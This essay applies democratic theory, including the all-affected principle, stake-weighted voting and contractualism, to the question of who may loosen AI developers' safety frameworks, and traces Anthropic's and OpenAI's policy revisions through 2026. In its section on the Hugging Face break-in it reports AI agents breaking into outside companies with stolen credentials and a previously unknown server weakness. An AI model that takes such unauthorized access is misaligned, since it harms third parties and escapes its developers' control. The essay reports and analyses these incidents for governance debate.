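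Robert Goodin gave the principle its most ambitious form in a 2007 article, *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*. His *Democratically Binding* (2011) restates it as the claim that everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda should have a part in making the decision.

The wording is so broad because narrower versions are circular. Suppose a board is deciding whether to drop a safeguard against biological misuse, and dropping it would expose millions of people to a new danger. Nobody can tell whom the outcome will affect until the vote is over, but the vote can't start until it's clear who may take part. Voters could also shrink the electorate by choosing an outcome that affects few people. The agenda causes the same trouble, because someone may have a strong interest in an option that nobody has proposed.

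Goodin's version avoids the circularity but gives nearly everyone a vote. He accepts that almost any decision could affect almost anyone, and concludes that in an ideal world everybody would vote on everything in one global democracy. He grants that existing states, language barriers and people's limited sympathy for strangers are obstacles. The principle therefore doesn't help settle who should vote on one company's safety framework, since the answer is the same for every company and government.

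Including unaffected people in a vote is harmless only if they abstain or the affected group is large. Goodin thinks it does no harm because they would vote at random and so make no difference to the result, but random votes rarely balance exactly. If five billion people voted at random, the typical gap between yes and no would be around 70,000 votes. A village of 5,000 people with their lives at stake would then get its way only slightly more often than in a coin toss.

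Other critics deny that being affected by a decision gives a person any right to vote on it. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Rights Theory* (2016) adapts an example of Nozick's in which Robert and Steve both want to marry Gjertrud. She chooses Robert, and Steve later dies miserable and alone. Her choice affected Steve deeply, but he has no claim to compensation, and giving him a vote on whom she marries would be stranger still. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, similarly asks whether someone who goes to one cinema must justify himself to the owner of the cinema next door.

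These examples work because the choosers are deciding what to do with their own lives and money. Gjertrud doesn't endanger Steve by turning him down, at least not in the way a leaking factory endangers its neighbours. Nozick also allows that governments must justify treating people differently, because they have no right to act on a whim. A board that decides how much danger the public will bear seems closer in this respect to a government than to someone choosing a film.

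Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, raises an objection that is harder to answer. A hiring decision matters enormously to the candidates, but nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. The employees of a firm bidding for a government contract have no right to help award it. In general, Miller argues, people whose interests are at stake can demand that the decision-makers give those interests due consideration. Sometimes the decision-makers should also consult them, and more rarely the people affected have a right to take part in the decision. He adds that giving them a vote may not help them, since the majority can carry on as before or harden its position against the newcomers.

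In Miller's examples, the candidates would bias people who are supposed to decide impartially. The directors of an AI company are already biased, because they gain from looser rules. By Miller's reasoning, a director who owns a lot of the company's shares is a poor choice to decide how much risk strangers should bear. Due consideration is worth less to outsiders when the people who must give it have a strong interest in ignoring them.

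Miller prefers a rival principle, which gives a vote to everyone subject to a body's decisions, meaning those it makes rules for and can force to obey. A safety framework binds only the company that wrote it, so this principle gives the public no claim to vote on changes to it, however dangerous. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find problems even in the best version of the principle. Miller himself thinks it is sometimes too narrow, since a residents' association that plans to repaint the neighbourhood should let the neighbours take part even though it can't force them to do anything. He also recommends asking whether a body should have power over an issue at all. Perhaps no developer's board, whatever its membership, should decide how much risk the public bears.

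### Weighting votes by stakes

Giving each outsider one vote would create a different problem. Suppose that a loosening benefits the company by 20 units and harms each of a million outsiders by 0.00001 units, or 10 in total. The outsiders would defeat it by a million votes to nine, although it does more good than harm.

In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey offer a solution: power should match stakes. In the simplest version, a vote counts for as much as the voter stands to gain or lose. The same loosening would then pass by 20 to 10, and one from which outsiders stood to lose 100 would fail by 100 to 20. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a more general result. They first adjust each person's interests so that a given gain counts for more if the person is badly off, then weight each vote by how much the choice affects the voter's adjusted interests. If everyone votes for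 what is best for them, the option with the higher sum of adjusted interests always wins.

They also argue that when stakes differ widely, weighting votes by stake shows people more respect than equal votes do, because equal votes let people with little at stake overrule those with much more at stake. A person with no stake should have no vote, which avoids Goodin's random voters. *Future People, the All Affected Principle* likewise finds that proportional influence fits democracy best if democracy's purpose is to add up people's interests.

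Setting the weights, though, requires measuring what each person stands to gain or lose. Anyone who could do that for a million people would hardly need a vote, since the votes would add only which side each person was on. With AI risks, people disagree about that measurement. If the company puts the total harm at 10 and its critics put it at 100, they will assign different weights and get opposite results.

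Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, defend weighting each person's vote only by how much the particular decision affects him. They imagine three people and three proposals, each of which matters immensely to a different person, who supports it, and very little to the other two, who oppose it. All three proposals fail if votes are equal but pass if votes are weighted, so weighting lets each person get his way on what matters most to him. Goodin and Ana Tanasoca instead propose giving everyone the same total voting power to spread over all the decisions that affect him. A person at risk from several AI developers would then have to divide his votes among them and would have fewer left for his own town or country.

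Weighting votes by stakes could also favour the rich, and in a vote on a safety framework the shareholders have the most money at risk. Angell and Huseby reply that having a lot of money at stake does not necessarily give someone a strong interest, and that autonomy matters more to people who have little of it. They concede that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people.

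The philosopher Niko Kolodny holds that a procedure that gives anyone a say should give everyone an equal say. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* argues against him that people can still relate as equals if different weights reflect different stakes. Even if Kolodny is right, his principle does not defend the present arrangement, because directors have votes on the safety framework and the public has none.

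### Accepting a small chance of grave harm

People accept a small chance of death when they drive to work or have an operation. Perhaps outsiders would have no good reason to refuse a small added risk from a company's decision, in which case the company might not need their votes.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed judging actions by whether we can justify them to others on grounds they could not reasonably reject. Ex ante contractualism applies this test to each person's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. *Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) gives a well-known example in which a virus threatens a million children. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a lasting injury. Another would give each child a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying and leave the survivors unharmed. If the second vaccine offers every child better prospects, none of them has a reasonable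 complaint against it beforehand, although about 1,000 will die.

A loosening could pass this test. Suppose it raises everyone's chance of dying in an attack by one in a million but speeds up medical research enough to lower everyone's chance of dying of disease by two in a million. Each person is safer overall, so it is hard to see what grounds anyone would have to object. This holds only if the benefit reaches the people who bear the risk and the estimates are right. If the chance of dying in an attack actually rises by three in a million, everyone is less safe.

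When the benefit goes to other people, the test can give alarming results, because it usually compares complaints one at a time instead of adding them up. In the nine-director example, a director who forgoes a harmful loosening loses about 2.2, and each outsider who accepts it loses 0.0001. The director has the strongest single complaint, even though the outsiders lose five times as much in total. A contractualist could reply that lost profits, however large, are a weaker kind of complaint than danger to life. But the same difficulty arises when all the losses are physical. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* describes a choice between releasing a hazard over Florida, where one known man would lose a leg, and releasing it over California, where each of forty million people would face a small risk of death. If that risk were one in a million, forty Californians would die on average, but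 none of them would have as strong a complaint beforehand as the man in Florida.

The alternative is to judge by what actually happens. Someone who dies then has a very strong complaint, even if his risk was tiny and he benefited from running it. This protects potential victims better, but it could rule out driving and most other ordinary activities. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* finds problems with both approaches and proposes counting both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live under.

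Ex ante comparisons also leave out whether people face a danger separately or together. If each of a million people runs an independent 1 in 1,000 risk of death, about 1,000 will die. If instead a single accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all of them, each person faces the same risk as before. Many people would consider the second danger worse, because it could destroy a whole community and leave nobody to rebuild it.

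The fact that nobody could reasonably reject a risk doesn't mean that everybody has accepted it. A surgeon must ask for a patient's consent even if the patient has no good reason to refuse the operation. Ex ante contractualism can help to show that loosening a safety rule is justified, but not that the public consented to it.

### Leaving the activity lawful

A more practical argument for consent is based on the law. Elected legislatures could forbid advanced AI development or require a licence for it. Where they have done neither, one might say that citizens have agreed to let companies make their own safety rules.

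One strength of this argument is that citizens are insiders in lawmaking, since they elect the legislators and can campaign for a change. Another is that the uncertainty missing in the boardroom exists here to some extent. People don't know which lawful activities they will want to take up and which will hurt them, so they can sensibly accept a general rule that people may do whatever the law does not forbid. As Brennan reads the *Calculus*, someone who accepts such a rule for its overall benefits also accepts the occasional losses voluntarily, at least at the constitutional level. Brennan also cites David Hume's point that the people who live under a constitution have not explicitly endorsed it.

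Whether lawfulness implies agreement depends on whether acts start out forbidden or allowed. Liberty Matters' *Buchanan's Communitarian Contractarianism* argues that Buchanan and Tullock implicitly start from a world in which every act is forbidden until everyone agrees to allow it. In that world, a lawful activity would have unanimous approval. The essay contrasts this with the political philosopher Anthony de Jasay's view that all acts are allowed at the start. Companies in most countries operate under something closer to Jasay's rule, so lawfulness shows only that an activity's opponents have not yet managed to restrict it. If 60 of 100 legislators want to restrict AI development but a restriction needs 67 votes, the activity stays lawful despite the majority's opposition.

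Leaving an activity lawful also doesn't mean accepting later changes in how companies carry it out. Some voters may have seen no need for a law because developers had published safety frameworks. If a company then loosens its framework, the legislature's earlier inaction isn't evidence that those voters accept the new terms.

People in other countries have given even less consent. Several leading developers are based in the United States, where about 4 per cent of the world's population lives. The rest cannot vote for Congress, though an accident or attack could reach them too. Their own governments can restrict what companies sell locally, but they can't easily stop development abroad. *Democratic Legitimacy and State Coercion* (Abizadeh 2010) argues that foreigners subject to a state's border controls have a right to take part in deciding them, which Miller disputes. The argument concerns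 coercion, so it may not apply to a government that leaves a company alone. But even if foreigners have no right to vote on American law, that law cannot count as their consent.

Future people can't vote anywhere. Goodin thinks existing voters can protect people in the near future reasonably well, since parents care about their children's interests. For people who cannot act for themselves, he resorts to guardians, like those who manage a child's inheritance. A guardian may look after the child's interests very well, but the child has not agreed to the guardian's decisions.

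## Who can change a developer's safety rules, and what they have changed

If the public hasn't consented to a company's safety rules, much depends on who can change them. At Anthropic and OpenAI, a small number of executives and directors can.

### The people who decide

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who carries out the policy, propose changes. The board of directors approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and list the changes. The company announced much the same procedure with its first version in 2023.

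The policy doesn't specify the size of the board or how many directors must agree. A board of five to eleven members that decides by simple majority needs three to six votes. The two proposers must also want the change, so perhaps four to eight people have to agree. If the two must act jointly, as the wording suggests, either can block a change by refusing to propose it, whether it loosens or tightens the policy. The directors can't formally propose a change themselves, although a board can always press its chief executive for one.

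The trustees can advise against an amendment but can't block it under this procedure. They have more say over some decisions made under the policy. Anthropic regularly publishes Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models. If it justifies going ahead largely by marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what would exist anyway given what its rivals do, both the board and the trustees must approve the report. A decision under the rules can therefore require more approvals than a change to the rules. Buchanan and Tullock expected the reverse, with wider agreement on a constitution than on decisions made under it.

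Reinterpreting the policy takes even fewer people than changing it. The Responsible Scaling Officer decides what the text means and how it applies, so k, the number of people who must agree, may be one.

At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the group first reads reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards and judges how much risk remains. This procedure governs safeguards for particular models. If amendments to the framework follow the same procedure and the chief executive makes the final decision, k is one there too, and OpenAI resembles the named road commissioner more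 than a voting body.

| | Anthropic, amendments | OpenAI, safeguard decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes or recommends | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group |
| Approves | Board of directors | Leadership |
| Advises or oversees | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Board's Safety and Security Committee |
| People entitled to decide (N) | Perhaps 5 to 11; the policy gives no number | Probably a few executives |
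| Consents needed (k) | 3 to 6 under majority rule, plus the proposers; the policy gives no voting rule | Possibly 1 |

Anthropic's procedure sets the same requirement for loosening its safety rules as for tightening them. The public can learn of a change on the day it takes effect.

### Changes before 2026

Anthropic's first revision, version 2.0 of October 2024, tightened some rules and loosened others. It added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development. A model that could copy itself and keep itself running would no longer automatically trigger stricter safety standards, only more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic also extended the longest interval between full assessments from three months to six. It admitted that its latest evaluations had come three days late under the old rule, and said the longer interval would prevent rushed, lower-quality work.

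In May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy narrowed the required protection against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. This protection is part of ASL-3, one of the levels into which the policy groups its safeguards. The ASL-3 standard already didn't require protection against the most sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. It reasoned that people seeking help with weapons were more likely to trick the model into answering than to steal it, and that few employees could carry out a theft anyway. That may well be right, but Anthropic first put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect that same month, so it narrowed the standard just before it had to meet it.

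OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 and removed persuasion, the danger that a model could manipulate people on a large scale. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the revision, including its new clause on what OpenAI may do if a rival releases a risky system without comparable safeguards. Fortune also pointed out that a persuasive chatbot isn't necessarily dangerous, since researchers at Cornell and MIT had found that talking to one could lead people to question conspiracy theories.

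The same revision strengthened other parts of the framework. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises its clearer structure and its attention to the company's internal use of misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend. But the commentary also complains that OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that a safeguard works, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Loosening is then harder to identify, because a company that has promised only to reduce a risk "sufficiently" can accept a weaker safeguard without changing the framework's wording.

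Harmful manipulation later returned as a covered risk in another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in 2026 to explain how it meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says that it overlaps with the Preparedness Framework, which also covers practices that go beyond the law. Those extra practices are the easiest for OpenAI to drop, since no law requires them.

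### The promise to pause

The largest loosening so far came on 24 February 2026, with version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable, which implied that the company would pause if it couldn't put those measures in place. Anthropic removed that wording in version 3.0, arguing that a developer that paused alone would let less careful ones take the lead.

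Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Stronger security moved to the recommendations. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this includes the research organization RAND's Security Level 4, which would protect a model's weights against theft by states. They also stress that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards.

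Outsiders were therefore probably no less safe the day after the change. They lost a promise about later models, and its value depends on whether Anthropic would have kept it. If a pause would have spared outsiders an expected loss of 100, dropping the promise leaves them worse off by 10 at a 10 per cent chance that the company would have paused, and by 90 at a 90 per cent chance. Williams and Freund thought a pause unlikely even under the old text, which had an exception for dangerous rivals. They still regret the change, because breaking a public promise would have attracted scrutiny and perhaps regulators.

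Anthropic also replaced a threshold that its models were approaching. Under the old policy, the company had to write an "affirmative case" if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. This document had to identify the main risks from misaligned models and show how the company had dealt with them. On 10 February, Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but that this was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy set a higher threshold and no longer required the affirmative case.

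The timing doesn't establish a motive. Anthropic had voluntarily published a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk, and version 3.0 requires a Risk Report every three to six months. But Buchanan and Tullock's veil of uncertainty is supposed to exclude situations like this one, where the people rewriting the rule could see which of their own models it was about to apply to.

Besides the Risk Reports, version 3.0 also newly requires Anthropic to publish a roadmap of safety goals and to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard if the cost is similar. Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably because of the added openness. They object that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October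 2026 the company declared one goal complete nearly three months early, after comparing its own system for finding ways around its safeguards with the results of its public bug bounties.

When one company loosens its safety rules, others may do the same. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first version, and Williams and Freund count eleven companies in total that have followed it. They worry that others will cite version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding comparable reports. If that happened, the harm to outsiders from a vote by Anthropic's board would include harm from models that Anthropic never built.

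### Thresholds that moved

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the changes to the policy since the previous report. Two concern the thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons.

In version 3.0, the research threshold was the ability to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the speed of progress or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic chose the speed of progress, which is harder to double because twice as much research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice as much progress. In July, it added that a model doesn't cross the threshold if overall progress is constant or slowing, even if it would be much slower without AI.

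For example, suppose AI capabilities used to improve by 100 units a year, and without help from AI the rate would now have fallen to 50. If AI tools bring it back to 100, they have doubled what the rate would otherwise be, but the company hasn't reached the threshold. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend isn't a sign of it. The company describes the April change as mostly a clarification. But both changes exclude readings under which stricter measures would have applied sooner, so on a strict view both loosen the rules.

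The change to the weapons threshold is harder to classify. Under the July text, a model crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it instead of recruiting one of the few hundred world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need. Anthropic says the May 2026 revision follows the real threat more closely. Whether the revision loosened the policy depends on which models would have crossed the old threshold but do not cross the new one.

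| Version | Requires less or permits more | Requires more |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Longer interval between assessments; self-copying no longer triggers stricter standards | New threshold for AI research |
| 2.1, March 2025 | No duty to define tests for the next safety level in advance | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
| 2.2, May 2025 | More insiders excluded from the security standard | None |
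| 3.0, February 2026 | No implied pause; stronger security only a recommendation | Risk Reports and a public roadmap |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Less demanding reading of the AI research threshold | None clear |
| 3.2, April 2026 | None | Trustees can ask for outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Unclear, since the weapons threshold changed | Unclear |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Narrower AI research threshold; complete Risk Reports for at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff | Public notice of redactions |

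If Anthropic required a larger majority for any revision that loosens any part of its policy, at least five of these eight revisions would have needed one (versions 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 3.0 and 3.4). Only version 3.2 clearly would not have. For versions 3.1 and 3.3, someone would first have had to decide whether a new definition counts as a loosening. Under the present procedure, that would probably be the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had also proposed the change.

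The narrower research threshold soon faced a test. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data at the company's invitation and estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He also acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot, which makes the work harder for others to check.

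A few days later Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article (Zinner, 2026), quotes the announcement from a 10 November amendment to the company's share prospectus. Anthropic based the decision on its rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A technical report dated the day before had said that Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself.

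So a model could still reach the threshold under the narrower definition, but the consequences of reaching it had changed. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to hold back any model whose risks it couldn't keep acceptable. Under version 3.4, it must pursue security research, keep central records of its AI development, test its models' alignment and publish Risk Reports, with an outside review if it redacts a report heavily. It has to pause only in some cases, which depend on what its rivals are doing.

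### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown weakness in Hugging Face's servers. According to a timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Hugging Face detected an intruder in its data-processing systems about a week before OpenAI announced on 21 July that its AI was responsible.

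Hugging Face had no vote on OpenAI's safety framework or model testing, yet it had to deal with the intrusion. It at least had engineers who could notice an intrusion, while other outsiders may take longer to learn what has happened to them. Google disclosed in September, only after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. When Anthropic's staff reviewed 141,000 past test runs, they found that Claude had broken into three organizations.

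None of this shows that loosening a framework caused the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's clearest loosening was to remove persuasion from its framework, a change with no obvious connection to stolen credentials.

The incident counts against the nine-director example's assumption that outsiders lose nothing while the old rules stay in force. OpenAI's framework was in force in July, and Hugging Face, an outsider, was still harmed. A veto over every loosening would not have helped Hugging Face, though a stricter rule for testing might have.

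### Stricter controls and pauses

Both companies tightened their practices in the months after the break-in. In August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which mostly dated from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. It added monitoring throughout development and introduced safeguards earlier. It had also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on models being prepared for release for two weeks. At the time of the announcement, it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run and much of its research on Astra, a forthcoming model with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI described these steps as part of a wider tightening, not only a response to the break-in.

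In late September OpenAI also halted the release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. According to KTVU, the company said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorized behaviour.

The new controls and the pauses clearly tighten OpenAI's safety rules. A rewrite of the framework could tighten or loosen them, and outsiders can tell which only by comparing the finished text with the old one. Thresholds that seemed remote in 2023 would now be a real burden on OpenAI, which gives its leaders reason both to strengthen the safeguards and to redefine the thresholds.

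Anthropic announced its own pause on 30 November 2026, in an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next one from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future ones. Anthropic postponed some launches because the safeguards against misuse weren't strong enough, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*.

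Anthropic is using the training delay to strengthen its defences. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that more than 100 additional employees are moving to safety projects and that the company has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

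Neither company needed to amend its framework to do this. Anthropic had stated in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but it is just as free to resume. A voluntary pause gives outsiders less assurance than a rule requiring the same pause would, because the executives who began it can end it without a board vote or a published amendment. Anthropic will also judge for itself whether its progress by January is good enough.

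Investors' response to the pause suggests that a company's owners may not always want looser rules. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, and the price rose 15.9 per cent on the day of Amodei's essay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, connects the rise with the announcement, which came as the company faced growing criticism from people who work on AI safety. A single day's trading is weak evidence, and Amodei called the delays costly. Still, if investors reward caution, directors who own shares have a selfish reason to vote for it, at least while the reward lasts.

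### Cheap agreement and an unmeasured cost

In Buchanan and Tullock's terms, both companies have a small N and a small k. Anthropic's decision costs seem low too. The first revision of its policy came almost 13 months after the original, but after version 3.0 the company made four more revisions in 134 days. A group that found it hard to agree could hardly have kept up that pace, though the dates don't show how much work went into each draft.

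Low decision costs are a reason to require more agreement. In the example of ten voters, cutting bargaining costs to a quarter raised the best rule from five consents to eight. A board that can approve an amendment every month or so could probably tolerate a stricter rule for loosening. This would protect outsiders only if the additional consents came from people who might refuse. The changelog lists only the proposals that passed, so it doesn't show whether any director has ever refused. A board that had approved eight proposals out of eight would leave the same public record as one that had approved eight out of eighty, so outsiders can't use it to estimate p(k), the chance that a harmful loosening gets through.

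Nobody has measured how loosening the rules changes the risk to outsiders either. A Risk Report assesses the danger from a company's models, but an estimate would require comparing the risk under the old rules with the risk under the new ones. The August report also states many of its conclusions in words such as "low" and "somewhat unlikely", which are hard to multiply by the number of people exposed.

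An increase in risk too small for current tests to detect could still do serious harm when millions of people are exposed. Anthropic admitted when it announced version 3.0 that the science of evaluation often isn't good enough to show whether a model has passed a threshold.

A rough estimate of the harm to outsiders might be enough to choose a voting rule. In the nine-director example, seven of nine was the best of the three rules whenever the harm to outsiders from a bad change was between about 14 and 141, so an estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction without changing the answer. Nobody has an estimate that accurate for the cases in which Anthropic and OpenAI have loosened their rules.

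## The argument that keeping a strict rule can also harm outsiders

Anthropic defends version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy partly by arguing that a company that keeps strict rules while its rivals don't can leave the public in more danger. In every example so far, loosening a safety framework has either raised the risk to outsiders or left it unchanged. If Anthropic is right, loosening can also lower that risk, and a board that needs seven of nine votes to loosen its framework will sometimes block a change that would have protected people.

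### Why a lone pause might backfire

In version 3.0, Anthropic argues that society should care about the combined risk from all developers. If one pauses to build safeguards while others continue without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

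Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, helped develop the idea of such policies with METR in 2023. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he recalls that one goal was to make developers work urgently on safeguards. He thought this didn't require an ironclad promise, because a company would be embarrassed to fall short of its own policy. Anthropic had also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would help persuade other companies and governments to act. Its strictest requirements were therefore partly a bet that others would be following similar ones by the time they applied.

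By February 2026 Anthropic thought it was losing that bet. US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and some of the strongest safeguards looked too hard for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that the highest of RAND's security standards, which would stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

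The ASL-3 safeguards had gone better. Anthropic says it introduced them alone and at reasonable cost, and that its policy led it to build stronger filters than it otherwise would have. Anyone deciding whether to loosen a rule should count the loss of that pressure against doing so.

Williams and Freund report another way a strict rule might harm outsiders. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. The strict rule could therefore have left outsiders with a misleading picture of the danger.

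### Clauses that let a developer relax if its rivals do

Anthropic's policy contained an escape clause from the start. Williams and Freund recount that the 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI would help to stop it. The second version, in 2024, was much broader. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then also invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

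OpenAI added a section on marginal risk to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Under that section, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released a dangerously capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival.

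If two companies must each remain more protective than the other, they can't keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other. Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 10 and a rival drops to 3. OpenAI could go down to 4, but a rival with the same clause couldn't cite that 4 as a reason to go below 3. A rival without the clause could still drop to 1, and OpenAI could then follow it to 2.

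Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy made the former exception the default. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to begin with strong future safeguards, which it could lower if rivals had none. It now begins with weaker ones and adds the stronger ones if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. In many circumstances, the old and new policies would lead to the same safeguards. They differ most when nobody knows what rivals are doing, because the stronger safeguards are no longer the default.

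These clauses also limit how much a voting rule can protect outsiders. A company that relaxes a safeguard under an escape clause is applying its framework, so it doesn't need the votes for an amendment. Even requiring all nine directors to approve changes to the text wouldn't prevent this.

### What each company leaves out of its accounts

An example with invented numbers shows a problem with counting only marginal risk. Two companies are developing advanced AI, and each can be strict or lax. The table gives the public's risk of a catastrophe, first assuming that a strict company with a lax rival keeps its influence, and then assuming that it loses that influence.

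| | Strict company keeps its influence | Strict company loses its influence |
|---|---|---|
| Both strict | 2% | 2% |
| One strict, one lax | 8% | 12% |
| Both lax | 10% | 10% |

In the middle column, when both companies are lax, each can point out that the risk would still be 8 per cent if it alone became strict, so it counts only 2 points as its own. Together they count 4 points. But the risk is 8 points higher than it would be if both were strict, so neither company counts the other 4 points.

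The missing points come from the first loosening, which raised the risk from 2 to 8 per cent. Once both companies are lax, each treats the other as having gone first. A fairer method would average over the two possible orders. Each company would then be responsible for 4 points, the average of 6 for loosening first and 2 for loosening second, and the two shares would add up to the full 8-point increase.

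Unlike the nine directors in the earlier example, who harmed outsiders by ignoring them, these two companies can harm outsiders even if they care only about the public. Suppose that a lax rule lets each company produce new medicines worth as much to the public as a 3-point cut in risk. Each company stays strict if its rival is strict, because loosening would add 6 points of risk, but loosens if its rival is lax, because loosening then adds only 2. When both are lax, the public gains medicines worth 6 points but bears 8 points of extra risk. The same thing happens whenever each company's medicines are worth between 2 and 4 points.

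Each company's choice therefore depends on what it expects from the other. If it thinks its rival is lax with probability q, it expects its own loosening to add 6 − 4q points. With medicines worth 3 points, it loosens once q exceeds 75 per cent, even if the rival is actually strict. OpenAI's promise to confirm a rival's conduct rigorously would prevent some of these mistakes. Anthropic's 2024 clause left more room for error because it also covered a rival that was merely on track to pass a threshold.

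### When a lone strict company makes things worse

Anthropic's argument depends on the numbers in the right-hand column. There, the risk is 12 per cent when one company is strict and the other lax, because the strict company loses customers, researchers and political influence, and its rival operates without its example or its safety research. If the strict company loosens its rules to keep up, the risk falls to 10 per cent. A voting rule that prevented this would harm outsiders, so outsiders who had a vote should support the loosening.

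The difference between the columns is the 4 points of risk added by the company's loss of influence. Loosening the rule removes those 4 points by restoring the influence, but the company's own laxer conduct adds 2. Loosening helps the public as long as the influence lowers risk by more than 2 points.

Outsiders are still by far the safest when both companies are strict, with a risk of 2 per cent. Under the new numbers, a company that loosens while its rival is strict raises the risk by 10 percentage points instead of 6. Loosening when the rival is lax lowers the risk by 2 points. If a company isn't sure about its rival, loosening therefore lowers the expected risk only if the chance that the rival is lax exceeds about 83 per cent.

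By its own account, Anthropic was not yet in the situation its argument describes when it adopted version 3.0, so dropping the promise to pause may not have added any risk immediately. But a promise to stay strict can also reassure an undecided rival, and Anthropic withdrew that reassurance before the situation arose.

The argument also compares carrying on with stopping altogether, but a company can hold back a single model and lose much less. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, quotes Amodei's claim that Anthropic likely gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Anthropic still held the largest initial public offering in history that November. It evidently kept its influence after a four-month delay, although it might lose it in a two-year pause.

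### Who estimates the risk

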